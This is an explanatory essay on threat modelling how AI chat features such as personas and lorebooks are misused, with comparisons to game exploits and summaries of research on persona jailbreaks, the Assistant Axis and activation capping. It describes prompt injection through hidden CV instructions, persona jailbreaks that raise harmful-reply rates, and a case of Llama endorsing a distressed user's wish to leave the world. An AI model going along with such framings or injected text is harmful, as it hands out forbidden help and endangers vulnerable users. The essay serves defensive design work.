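# Threat modelling the misuse that an AI product's own features make possible

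## Product features, unintended uses and threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out how a system could lead to harm and deciding what to do about it, preferably before anyone depends on the system. It developed in software security, where engineers used it to look for ways an intruder could steal data or take over a machine. Developers of AI products now apply it to a wider set of problems, including the unintended uses that customers find for ordinary features.

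These products run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they receive. Companies add features around the model. A *persona* is a character for the model to speak as. In a roleplay mode, the user and the model act out a fictional scene together. A *lorebook* is a set of background facts, each of which the software inserts into the conversation when a trigger word appears. Each feature lets customers do new things, some of which are harmful in ways the designers never considered.

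Misuse makes up a large share of the recorded harm from AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dated January 2016 to September 2026, and 43% of them fell under malicious actors and misuse. The databases rely heavily on press coverage and the category covers all kinds of AI systems, so the figure roughly indicates the scale of the general problem, but we can infer little about any one feature from it.

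### What a feature is for and what it permits

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, gives the example of a stone that fits the hand, which can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob, and none of these uses rules out the others. A knife affords both cutting and being cut. Affordances depend on the animal, since a seat at knee height for an adult is too high for a small child. They do not depend on whether anyone wants them, so a postbox affords posting a letter even to a passer-by who has none to post.

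Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988 with a narrower meaning. In *Affordances and Design* he later wrote that he should have said "perceived affordance", because a designer cares mainly about whether users can tell that an action is possible. In *Signifiers, not affordances* (2008) he urged designers to forget affordances and provide *signifiers*, his word for any perceivable cue to what one can do. Signifiers include the trails that other people leave, such as a path worn across a field.

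Gibson's sense is more useful for studying misuse. A designer who attends only to perceived affordances will ask whether people can find a feature, and may never ask what else it lets them do. An affordance of an AI product is anything the product lets a person do, whether or not its designers intended it. A persona feature might be meant for entertainment or language practice, but it permits much more because its text box accepts a description of any character. Gibson's point about the size of the sitter also applies, since a practised writer can do more with that box than a novice.

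### Bugs, feature misuse and policy failures

Suppose an app lets people write characters and chat with them, and its developers have a rule that only the owner may read a private character. A flaw in the code that breaks this rule by letting another user open the character is a *bug*, and a programmer can repair it.

A teenager using a character-chat app might create a character modelled on a classmate, have it say humiliating things, and share the screenshots around the school. The app has stored a character and produced dialogue in its voice, as its developers intended. This is *feature misuse*, in which someone uses a working feature to cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, states the general point: "Correct instruction-following alone cannot prevent harm when the instruction itself is harmful."

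In a *policy failure*, by contrast, the model gives help that its developers decided it should never give and trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input that someone writes to cause such a failure.

In practice the cases overlap. A user who writes a forbidden request as a character's words is misusing a working feature to cause a policy failure. The persona is an *elicitation route*, a way of framing input that draws out a reply the model would not give by default. The whole path, from the feature through the user's action to the harm, is a *misuse vector*. Video game players have a related word, *exploit*, for using a system's working rules to gain an advantage its designers did not intend.

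Ordinary security review works well for bugs. A reviewer starts from a predefined boundary, such as which accounts may read which files, and looks for an input that crosses it. The teenager in the classmate case crosses no such boundary, because they have permission to write a character, send messages and copy the replies. The server logs look like any other user's. The harm comes from what the words mean and what happens to them afterwards, which access rules don't cover.

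The same gap appears in the rules that companies set for outside researchers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and their disclosure policies, which tell researchers which flaws a company wants to hear about and may pay for. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. The policies accepted reports of improper access to data nine times and never excluded them. They accepted jailbreaks three times and excluded them eight times, and accepted harmful or insecure output ten times and excluded it twelve times. Google's reason, which gave the study its title, was that abuse risks are often inherent to product features, and the company sends abuse reports to a separate channel. It also argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that a full remedy may be infeasible.

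Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. A company can still work internally on problems that it doesn't pay anyone to report. OpenAI now runs a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the program doesn't reward jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily searchable information.

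### How a chat product assembles the context

A chat model keeps no running memory of a conversation from one reply to the next. Each time the user presses send, the product's software gathers everything that should bear on the reply and joins it into one text, the *context*. It usually begins with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions of the company that operates the product. Take an innkeeper in a fantasy story app:

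| Piece of the context | Who wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator | You play characters in a family-friendly story app. Keep replies short. |
| Persona | The user who created the character | You are Marta Fenn, keeper of the Lantern Inn. You are cheerful and love gossip. |
| Lorebook entry, with the trigger word "bridge" | The same user | The bridge below the inn washed out in spring. Travellers take the ferry, which stops at dusk. |
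| Story so far | The player and the model | A traveller has come in after dark, soaked, and Marta has served soup. |
| Latest message | The player | Can I get across the bridge tonight? |

The software found "bridge" in the latest message and pasted in the lorebook entry. The model then continues the combined text. In a likely reply, Marta explains that the bridge is gone and the ferry has stopped, so the traveller should take a room. If the entry had described a sound new bridge, she would probably have sent the traveller to it, because nothing else in the context describes the bridge's condition.

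Products do label each piece of a model's input. In the usual scheme, which *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes, each message has a role (system, user or assistant), the system message comes first, and the model is trained to give it priority when a later message conflicts with it. But the labels reach the model as part of the same sequence as the messages. In the template for the model Qwen3, which *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) prints in full, a start marker and the word "user" come before the message, and an end marker comes after it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records that other model families use quite different markers, which work because each model was trained on text containing its own.

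David C compared language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In a database, a programmer can enforce a separation between commands and data, so that nothing a customer types into a form runs as a command. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. So if a recruiter's tool feeds CVs to a model for scoring, an applicant can hide an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it.

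Researchers keep trying to add the missing separation between instructions and other text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains models on tags that mark some text as instruction and the rest as material to read, even if that material is worded as a command. David C thinks this general kind of training can reduce the risk but doubts that anything will remove it, because the model has learned the distinction and may fail to apply it.

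This leaves a company with firm control only over the product's own software. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. The software can decide what enters the context and where it goes, but nothing enforces how the model weighs the text once it is there. If the app puts Marta's description inside the system message, the model may give her words the priority it was trained to reserve for the operator's.

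### Refusal

*Refusal* is when a model declines to give help that its developer's policy rules out. Developers mostly train this behaviour after the model has learned to produce text. They write a policy, collect requests that it allows and requests that it rules out, and train the model on replies that help with the former and decline the latter. In a further stage, human raters or another model compare several replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Too much of this training makes the model refuse harmless questions, so developers also train against needless refusals. The resulting tendency to refuse depends on the whole context, so a model that declines a plain request may answer it when a character makes it inside a story. That answer can still be vague or wrong, so careful tests count *harmful compliance*, a reply that gives the harmful help requested,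 separately from a failure to refuse.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack organises threat modelling around four questions, starting with "What are we working on?" In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) prefers this to asking what a team is building, which invites people to reopen everything they have already made. A team that is adding a lorebook this month should look at the lorebook. For AI, the answer also depends on where the model comes from. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* separates teams that train their own model, teams that operate an existing one, and teams that call one over a network. The maker of the innkeeper app is probably in the last group, able to change what goes into the context but not to retrain the model.

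The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad, so people can answer it without arguing over what counts as a threat or knowing STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack on software. This makes it useful for finding feature misuse, which a list of attacks can easily omit. For example, someone could write a real person into the app as a character, or fill a lorebook with false medical facts. Teams sometimes record such answers as *misuse cases*, short accounts of how a person could abuse a function. Microsoft warns against dismissing rare ones, since an event that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

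A team can answer Shostack's question "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. Sometimes the right response is to drop part of the feature. Shostack gives the example of a company that collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up, never uses them again, and concludes that keeping them is not worth the burden of protecting them.

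The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a fairly mechanical check that the team had drawn a diagram and found some threats. Shostack now also uses it to ask whether the work was worth the effort and whether later tests and incident reports show fewer or milder problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* requires only a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long term. Either version of the question is hard to answer for feature misuse, because a misused feature leaves no failed login or crash to count.

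### Who misuses a feature, and who is harmed

Microsoft has teams ask who the adversary is, what that person wants and how the system could help them. Only some of the people who matter here are adversaries, so it helps to think of four kinds of people, though one person can be several of them in an evening.

The *curious user* wants to see what the product will do. They might give Marta a secret criminal past or ask her whether she knows she is a program. Most of this exploration is harmless, and it is also how people discover things the product lets them do that its designers missed.

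The *performer* has an audience, perhaps followers on a video site or a forum that swaps screenshots. A polite refusal would bore that audience, so the performer has a reason to keep trying after the curious user has lost interest, and to publish the result. A published screenshot is like Norman's worn path because it shows the next person what to try.

The *person with a harmful aim* wants to use the output outside the conversation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that how much the product helps depends on the person's expertise, the task, the model's reliability and the available tools. A shocking reply that would please a performer is useless to someone who needs working instructions, so a test that measures only how often a model gives shocking replies will misjudge this risk.

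Another case is the *user harmed without seeking it*. Allmendinger and colleagues describe an incident in November 2024 in which Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die. Microsoft lists less obvious patterns, in which people overestimate a system, rely on its mistakes or assume safeguards that do not exist. Someone who has talked to Marta every night for a year may take advice from her that they would question from a stranger. Testers who play only the attacker are unlikely to find that problem.

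People outside the conversation can also suffer, such as the classmate in the earlier example, who may never have opened the app. Earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that those harmed in AI incidents are often third parties, groups or society at large, so a threat model that lists only users will miss some of the victims.

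## How game players find and spread exploits

Players have been finding unplanned uses for video games since at least the 1980s and have written down much of what they found. Their record is useful to anyone adding a persona or a lorebook to an AI product, because in both cases a company gives a working feature to many people, and some of them use it in ways the designers did not expect.

### Cheating without tampering

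People use "cheating" for very different things. Yan and Randell (2005), in *A Systematic Classification of Cheating in Online Games*, sorted the cheating they knew of into 15 forms and classified each by the weakness it exploits, the kind of failure it causes and who does it. Some forms are ordinary computer attacks, such as stealing a password or breaking into the game's server. In others, players alter the software on their own machines, for example to make walls transparent.

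Several forms of exploit need no tampering with the game, and these are the closest to feature misuse. Two StarCraft players could both climb the rankings by taking turns losing to each other. A player could disconnect when about to lose, which takes no technical skill. In Habitat, an early shared virtual world, a pricing mistake let players buy items from a vending machine and sell them to a pawn shop for more. Some players became millionaires overnight by doing this repeatedly.

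Yan and Randell concluded that the traditional aims of computer security (confidentiality, integrity, availability and authenticity) could not account for everything on their list, so they added fairness. The Habitat millionaires had permission to buy and sell, just as the teenager in the classmate example had permission to write a character.

### The stages of an exploit

Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time, show most clearly how an exploit begins because they publish what they find. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) examines 237 glitches in four Super Mario games from 1985 to 1996 and reports that glitch hunters don't typically use the automated tools that security researchers use to find bugs. Instead, they reverse-engineer the game, try to recreate odd events from isolated reports, and sometimes repeat one action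 over and over in case something goes wrong. This *probing* requires little except time.

Eventually someone gets a *surprising result*, which doesn't have to come from a programming error. Forward and colleagues classed 14 of the 237 glitches as "correct but surprising behavior". In Super Mario 64, for example, players can collect far more coins than the usual limit, because destroying one enemy's fire produces more coins and the game lets Mario pick up whatever appears. The researchers judged each glitch by how it looked in play, without the source code, so the count is approximate. Speedrunners also find techniques that involve no glitch. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) describes a category called "hidden affordances", which means making the best possible use of mechanics that the designers intended.

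A surprise that happens once is of little use until other people can repeat it, and *reproduction* can be slow. Players of The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier. Someone then did it by accident, but players took years more to reproduce it. Forward and colleagues reproduced all but three of the glitches in the three older Mario games but lacked the skill to perform those in Super Mario 64.

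After someone discovers a glitch, players give it a short name, such as Wall Jump or Pipe Death, and describe it on a wiki, typically with a link to the discoverer's video. People who would never have found the glitch themselves can then look it up.

Players also spread exploits through video and word of mouth. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) describes a recording in which a streamer learned from a teammate how to put a gun turret on top of a truck in Call of Duty: Warzone, which the game should not allow. The truck began to sink into the ground and one of the group died in the game. The players found it hilarious, and viewers picked out the scene in the comments as the best part of the video. This reaction was the performer's reward, and it didn't depend on the trick helping the group win.

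If an advantage is valuable enough, people may *sell or automate* it. De Paoli and Kerr (2010), in *We Will Always Be One Step Ahead of Them*, studied Tibia, an online fantasy game with an estimated 300,000 players. Outside companies sold bots, programs that carry out repetitive parts of the game for the player. The researchers kept a character in the game for at least six hours a week and read 379 discussion threads on the official forums and 442 on the bot companies' forums, all about an anti-cheating campaign that began in early 2009. Customers need no skill to use a bot, and sellers have an income to defend whenever the developer introduces a countermeasure.

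After an exploit is patched, players look for the next one, and the patch itself can provide it. Some online Go services dealt with players who disconnected to avoid losing by making a rule that anyone who dropped out and didn't return in time would forfeit the game. Yan and Randell saw cheaters exploit this rule by flooding an opponent's connection until it failed. The service recorded the opponent as the one who had left, and the cheater stayed away until the time ran out and the opponent forfeited.

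### The EVE Online faction warfare exploit

Some players can skip most of the probing by working out an exploit from the documentation. This happened in 2012 in EVE Online, a space game in which players run most of the economy. Its developer, CCP Games, had released an expansion called Inferno that awarded *loyalty points* to players who destroyed enemy ships in a war between factions. Players could exchange the points for items, then sell the items for ISK, the game's main currency.

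The size of the award depended on the value of whatever the player destroyed. CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains that the software based this value on a rolling average of the prices players had paid. One or two large purchases could shift the average for a rarely traded item. A player could push up an item's average price, load a ship with cheap copies, and destroy the ship with a second character enlisted on the other side. The player lost little but received points as if the goods were valuable, and could repeat this as often as they liked.

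*Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (Aryth, 2012), a forum post by the leader of a large player alliance's economic group, gives the players' account. CCP had published the reward formula before release, and the group built a spreadsheet to look for weaknesses. The formula paid one point for every 10,000 ISK of value destroyed, and a point was worth about 2,000 ISK once a player converted it into goods and sold them. Someone who destroyed honestly priced goods would therefore get back about a fifth of their value, and CCP relied on that loss to prevent manipulation.

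The weakness is easy to see in symbols. Let V be the price the formula uses for an item and C what the item really costs the player:

- points earned per item = V / 10,000
- cost of each point in ISK = 10,000 × C / V

Each point sells for 2,000 ISK. If V equals C, a point costs 10,000 ISK, so players would lose money on it. They make a profit only once V is more than five times C, which brings the cost of a point below its sale price.

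The group began with an item called a datacore, which the game valued at 317,000 ISK. Their faction's store sold it at a discount, for 25,000 ISK plus 25 points. By the formula, destroying one should earn 31.7 points, but a bug paid out for cargo that survived an explosion as well as cargo that did not, which doubled the reward. Aryth gives the doubled figure as 63.5 points. With each point counted at 2,000 ISK, the sums come out as follows:

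| Per datacore | With the bug | After CCP fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 63.5 | 31.7 |
| Value of those points | 127,000 ISK | 63,400 ISK |
| Cost (25,000 ISK and 25 points) | 75,000 ISK | 75,000 ISK |
| Profit or loss | 52,000 ISK gain | 11,600 ISK loss |

This agrees with Aryth's statement that the fix made the scheme unprofitable. The table implies a cost of about 1,180 ISK per point, while the post gives 1,390, and the cost of lost ships may explain the difference. The group called turning points into more points "dubstepping".

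CCP had fixed the bug but left the formula unchanged. To learn how the average worked, the group traded a nearly worthless implant among themselves for billions of ISK and watched its official value rise. They then did the same with an unwanted item from the faction store, after which they paid only 81 ISK per point. Under the simplified formula above, getting points at that rate requires an official price more than 120 times the real cost.

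Nobody seems to know exactly how much the exploit earned. CCP Games confirms that five players used it for about two weeks but gives no sum in ISK. Engadget reported five trillion ISK, and its *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* (2012) put the value at $175,000. CCP's Sean Conover told Prima Games that the players had farmed points "in the low single-digit billions" and doubted that anyone had really calculated the total. At 2,000 ISK each, 2.5 billion points would come to five trillion ISK, so the figures are compatible. But the group was selling so much that prices were collapsing, so the dollar figure is a rough conversion at best. The falling prices also hurt other players, because the goods they bought with points earned in the ordinary way were now worth less.

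### Rules that depend on what the user supplies

CCP used the market price to measure an item's worth, but the price of a rarely traded item was whatever the last buyer chose to pay, and that buyer could be the person collecting the reward. Any rule has the same fault if it depends on an input controlled by the person who benefits from it.

Designers of online games have long known one version of this fault. Koster (2008) repeats the old maxim, "The client is in the hands of the enemy." The client is the program on the player's own computer, and a player can alter it to report anything. But in the EVE case, the prices sat on CCP's own servers and each trade was real, so securing the server would not have helped. A designer has to ask who can change each value that a rule uses, and how much it would cost them.

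The same question applies to the innkeeper app. Suppose the operator's instructions allow adult themes whenever the story's background facts list the player as over 18. If players can write those facts, players of any age can unlock adult themes. Players of Where Winds Meet, a martial arts game with AI-driven characters, found a similar exploit by telling the characters that something had happened.

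### Abuse without a bug in LambdaMOO

EVE's players made money from a badly chosen input. A case from 1993 involved no faulty formula, and the damage was personal.

LambdaMOO was a virtual house made entirely of text, which ran on a Xerox research computer in California. Each visitor controlled a character and could read what the characters in the same room said and did. Members could build objects for the house. One kind of object, the voodoo doll, let its user type a sentence describing an action, which others then read as something another person's character had done.

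The Village Voice's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993) tells how, one evening in March, the student behind a character named Mr. Bungle used a voodoo doll to put several other characters through scenes of sexual violence. Someone threw Mr. Bungle out of the room, but the doll worked just as well from a distance. The attacks went on until a long-standing member shut him in a cage that blocked the doll's powers. The woman who played legba, one of the victims, later told the reporter that she was crying as she wrote about it to the other members.

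The voodoo doll worked as programmed, and Mr. Bungle didn't need to break into anyone's account. In a message quoted by The Village Voice, legba wrote that "mostly voodoo dolls are amusing" and argued that restrictions tended to cause more trouble than they prevented. The harm came from the ability to attribute words and acts to someone who had not chosen them. A persona feature gives users the same ability when they model a character on a real person.

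LambdaMOO also had no agreed way to respond. Four months earlier, its administrators had announced that they would stop making social decisions and only carry out what the community wanted. Within days of the attack, as many as 50 members called for Mr. Bungle's deletion. Some objected that no rule forbade what he had done, and others wanted better software for blocking abusers rather than punishment. A company that launches a feature like this can expect the same argument and would do better to have it before launch.

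### Who cheats, and whether cheating spreads

Many people who exploit games belong to groups, unlike Mr. Bungle, who acted alone. For *Playing Against the Grain*, Meades (2013) interviewed and observed Xbox 360 players who hunted glitches, modified games or harassed other players (known as *griefing*). Meades argues that these players acted partly out of hostility, but also to gain identity, status and recognition.

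*A Community-based Investigation of Cheating in Online Multiplayer Games* (Cho, 2023) is an Oxford thesis based on 88 interviews. It describes cheating as having grown from isolated acts into large communities across many platforms. Members cooperate and support one another, though there is also conflict, gatekeeping and abuse. Developers and sellers supply cheats to people who could not make their own.

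One way to organise these observations is *routine activity theory*, from criminology, which holds that a crime occurs when a motivated offender finds a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. In *The Slippery Slope*, Cho, Lusthaus and Flechais applied the theory to earlier interviews with 70 people, including 14 cheat developers and 19 community moderators, and to 12 published studies. They found parallels between game cheating and cybercrime, including anonymity, the drive to win and an ongoing contest between attackers and defenders. They did not test whether one leads to the other, and they warned against treating every cheat as a future criminal. For a product team, the theory is mainly a reminder that even if it can do little about motives, it could make a feature less rewarding to abuse or watch its use more closely.

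It is harder to establish whether cheating spreads from player to player. For *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network*, Blackburn, Simha and colleagues collected data in March and April 2011 on 12,479,765 accounts on Steam, a large online game store. Of these, 720,469 carried a public mark showing that the store's anti-cheat system had caught them. Nearly 70% of unmarked players had no marked friends, while for 70% of marked players, at least a tenth of their friends were marked. When the researchers divided the data into 180-day periods, they found that newly marked players in each period already had more marked friends than a random sample of unmarked players did. They took this as a sign that cheating spreads through friendship.

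The pattern could have other causes. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that three processes can produce the same patterns in such data: people influence their friends, people choose friends who resemble them, and people's own traits drive their behaviour. Telling these apart requires strong assumptions. Two players might both cheat because they met on a server where cheating was common, or because they became friends over a shared dislike of losing. The dates in the Steam data also show when someone first noticed a mark, which could be well after the ban.

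A game that picks opponents at random removes much of this difficulty. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) analyses 1,146,941 matches of the shooting game PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds from March 2019. Nearly two million people played in these matches, and 6,161 of them were banned for cheating. Kim and Tsvetkova counted how often a player met a cheater and then began cheating within seven days. For comparison, they shuffled the players' places within each match 1,000 times and counted again.

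Players who had only watched cheaters, or had only been killed by them, did not take up cheating more often than chance would predict. Only players who had experienced both did, and the evidence was clearest when each had happened more than once. The method cannot measure the size of the effect, but Kim and Tsvetkova judge it weak. They also had to estimate when each cheater started, and for about 70% of cheaters they estimated two days before the ban.

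Both studies concern players who used banned software, so they are only indirect evidence about tricks that anyone can perform within the rules. A person can copy such a trick from a video without buying anything, and perhaps without any risk, so I expect these tricks to spread more easily than cheat software. Neither study tested that.

### Why some players stay silent

Speedrunners publish exploits because an audience rewards them. Players who make money from an exploit have an incentive to keep it secret, since a report leads to a patch and may draw attention to what they have already taken.

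In an earlier case of this kind in EVE, a bug let players' space stations produce materials that should not have existed. CCP Lilith's *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (2009) says that a relatively small number of players had used the bug "on an industrial scale". Engadget's *CCP Games releases findings on EVE starbase exploit investigation* (2009) reports that CCP found more than 200 reactors producing the materials and traced the economic effects back to 2005. CCP estimated the proceeds at 6.7 trillion ISK, or up to about 12 trillion counting what players had since done with the money. CCP Games' *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* says that staff searched old support requests and could not confirm that anyone had reported the bug in 2004, 2005 or 2006.

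The five players of 2012 used the exploit for two weeks, told CCP about it, and then published an account of it. A company that learns about misuse mainly from public posts will therefore hear a lot about exploits that make good stories and much less about those that someone is quietly relying on. Among the users of an AI product, those with harmful aims have the least reason to post about what they find.

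### How studios respond

The obvious response is to *patch* the game. In the 2012 case, CCP first adjusted some prices by hand, a change announced on 21 June in *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points* (CCP Navigator, 2012). CCP later changed the system to stop average prices drifting so far from real ones. Old console games rarely got such fixes, which is one reason speedrunners can still use glitches from the 1980s.

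Studios can also ban the people involved, as CCP did over the starbase bug. Steam's anti-cheat system delays its bans and issues them in waves, which slows the arms race with cheat makers but lets the cheating continue in the meantime. Banned players can also lose friends. When Blackburn and colleagues looked at the network again in October 2011, 43% of newly marked players with public profiles had fewer friends than in the spring, compared with 25% of unmarked players.

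A *rollback* reverses the gains from an exploit. CCP Games seized the five players' points and store items, and said it would remove their profit and return the ISK (the in-game currency) they had put in. It let them keep their accounts because they had come forward, and gave the one who reported the exploit the usual reward, but said that players should report an exploit before using it. As Engadget pointed out, market manipulation had always been legal in EVE Online, so the line between legal trading and exploiting was less clear.

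Sometimes a studio adopts the exploit as a feature. In Starsiege: Tribes, a 1998 shooting game, players discovered that they could slide across the map at great speed by jumping repeatedly down a slope. They called it skiing, and later games in the series built it in. Money can also affect the decision. Backus retells a case in which a studio patched a bug that let players avoid paying for something and gave them an unfair advantage. The same studio declared a feature of another bug, which only made collecting materials a little quicker.

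Players seem to accept exploits that don't harm others. Backus interviewed six players, recruited through acquaintances, who generally enjoyed glitches until someone used one against another player. One said the fun fades "the moment it starts to impact the other person's game". Six people can't represent players in general, but an AI company could sensibly make the same distinction. Its users should still be able to get Marta the innkeeper to speak in rhyme, but not to impersonate a classmate.

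### How far the comparison with AI products holds

The conditions that produce exploits in games also exist in AI products, and some are stronger there. A popular chatbot has a huge number of users, and each attempt takes only a sentence of typing. People who find exploits can earn status, as Fortnite players did when they got an AI-voiced Darth Vader to swear, or as people do when they post jailbreaks to forums devoted to them. Copying an exploit also takes less skill, because anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chatbot, while a speedrunner may need months of practice to perform a trick that someone else has fully explained.

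Reproducing an exploit works differently in a language model than in a game. A game runs fixed rules, so the same inputs in the same situation have the same effect, and even the "random" events in Super Mario 64 come from a number generator that speedrunners have learned to manipulate. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same message may get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. The company may also replace the model the following week. Testers therefore have to measure how often an elicitation route succeeds over many attempts, and measure it again when the model changes.

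Success is also harder to recognise with a chatbot than in a game. A speedrunner can see that Mario is on the other side of the wall, and EVE's players could count their points. Someone who gets forbidden instructions out of a chatbot may not know whether they are correct, so the methods that become well known may not be the ones that give accurate help.

Repairs are also less certain for an AI product than for a game. CCP could find the faulty formula and change it, and an AI company can repair its product's own software in the same way. But a model's refusals come from training, and more training may stop one wording of a request while leaving others that work.

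Finally, most harm from game exploits stays in the game, with exceptions such as legba's distress and the malware that criminals hide in cheat tools. CCP could undo much of the 2012 damage by editing a database. An AI company can delete a character or close an account, but it can't take back a screenshot that has spread around a school or instructions that someone has already copied.

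## What a persona changes in a model

A persona is only text in the context, yet it can make a model less likely to refuse requests. The usual explanation is that a model learns from novels, interviews and forum arguments to predict what very different speakers would say next. Later training makes it good at producing one speaker, a helpful assistant that declines certain requests, but the model can still produce the others.

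The AI company Anthropic calls this account the *persona selection model* and describes language models as "actors or authors capable of simulating a vast repertoire of characters", one of which is the assistant. If the account is right, whether a model refuses a request depends partly on which character it is simulating. Asking it to speak as a smuggler makes a smuggler's words more likely, and those may include things the assistant would not say.

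The account leaves open how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains, as the LessWrong post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out. There is also evidence that a persona doesn't entirely replace the assistant. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, examined *features*, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that often match a recognisable concept. They had a small Google model reply as its default assistant, reply as one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and write stories. In the middle of the network, the assistant and the personas had 44 features in common, but the assistant and the stories had only seven. The personas seem to have been built on top of the assistant. None of the four was hostile or criminal, though, so the finding may not extend to the characters people use for jailbreaks.

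### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a persona moves a model from its usual character. It studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internals anyone can inspect.

The researchers began with 275 roles, ranging from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. With another model's help, they wrote five system prompts for each role. They combined each prompt with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They also collected 1,200 replies from each model acting as its ordinary self. A separate model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the failures.

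While a model writes, each of its layers (successive stages of processing) produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the replies in which the model played a given role. The resulting *role vector* summarises the model's internal state in that role. They computed separate vectors for full and partial performances of a role.

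The researchers then looked for the direction in which the role vectors differed most. In all three models it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and reviewers, and the default assistant sat close to the evaluators' extreme. This suggested a simple definition of the *Assistant Axis*:

- axis = average activations as the default assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

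Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (6, 2) for the assistant and (2, 2) for the roles. Subtracting the roles' average from the assistant's would give an axis of (4, 0), so only the first number would measure how assistant-like a reply was. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the subtraction works the same way.

This axis could accompany a change of character without causing it, so the researchers tested its effect by adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, during replies. When Qwen was asked its name while playing a debugger, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When steered much further, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

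They also tried the axis on versions of two models from before assistant training. Pushing these towards the assistant made them complete sentences about their purpose in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the idea that companies build the assistant largely out of human characters the model already knows.

### Persona jailbreaks and distance from the assistant

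Lu and colleagues paired persona-based jailbreaks from a dataset published in 2023 with questions from 44 categories of harm. Each jailbreak tells the model to be somebody likely to comply. Across 1,100 such pairs, the models gave harmful replies between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% when asked the questions without the jailbreaks. A model judged the replies and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

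Those jailbreaks were designed to defeat refusals, so the rates are weak evidence about Marta Fenn, the cheerful innkeeper from the earlier example. A second experiment is closer to the case of an ordinary persona. The researchers gave Qwen and the other models a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful question. They used 2,750 openings (275 roles with ten questions each) and 440 harmful follow-ups for each opening. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

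Squaring those correlations shows that distance from the assistant accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. The character the model has moved towards also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A product that raised an alarm whenever a character moved far from the assistant would therefore flag both. Replies near the assistant end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the assistant makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

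In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that in two small models, the internal direction associated with refusal is nearly independent of the Assistant Axis, although persona affects whether the models express a refusal.

A model can move along the axis without being given a persona. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the models they were studying. The studied models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one case, a simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. This is a clear example of a user being harmed without seeking it. Models may drift more during coding than these results suggest, since *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models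 from ten organisations and found that some drifted substantially in long coding sessions.

### Activation capping

If harmful replies become more likely as a model leaves the assistant's usual range, one remedy is to stop it leaving. Lu and colleagues call their method *activation capping*. At chosen layers, for every token, the software replaces the activations h using this rule:

**h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)**

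Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, h·v is the position of the current activations along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If h·v is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If h·v is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

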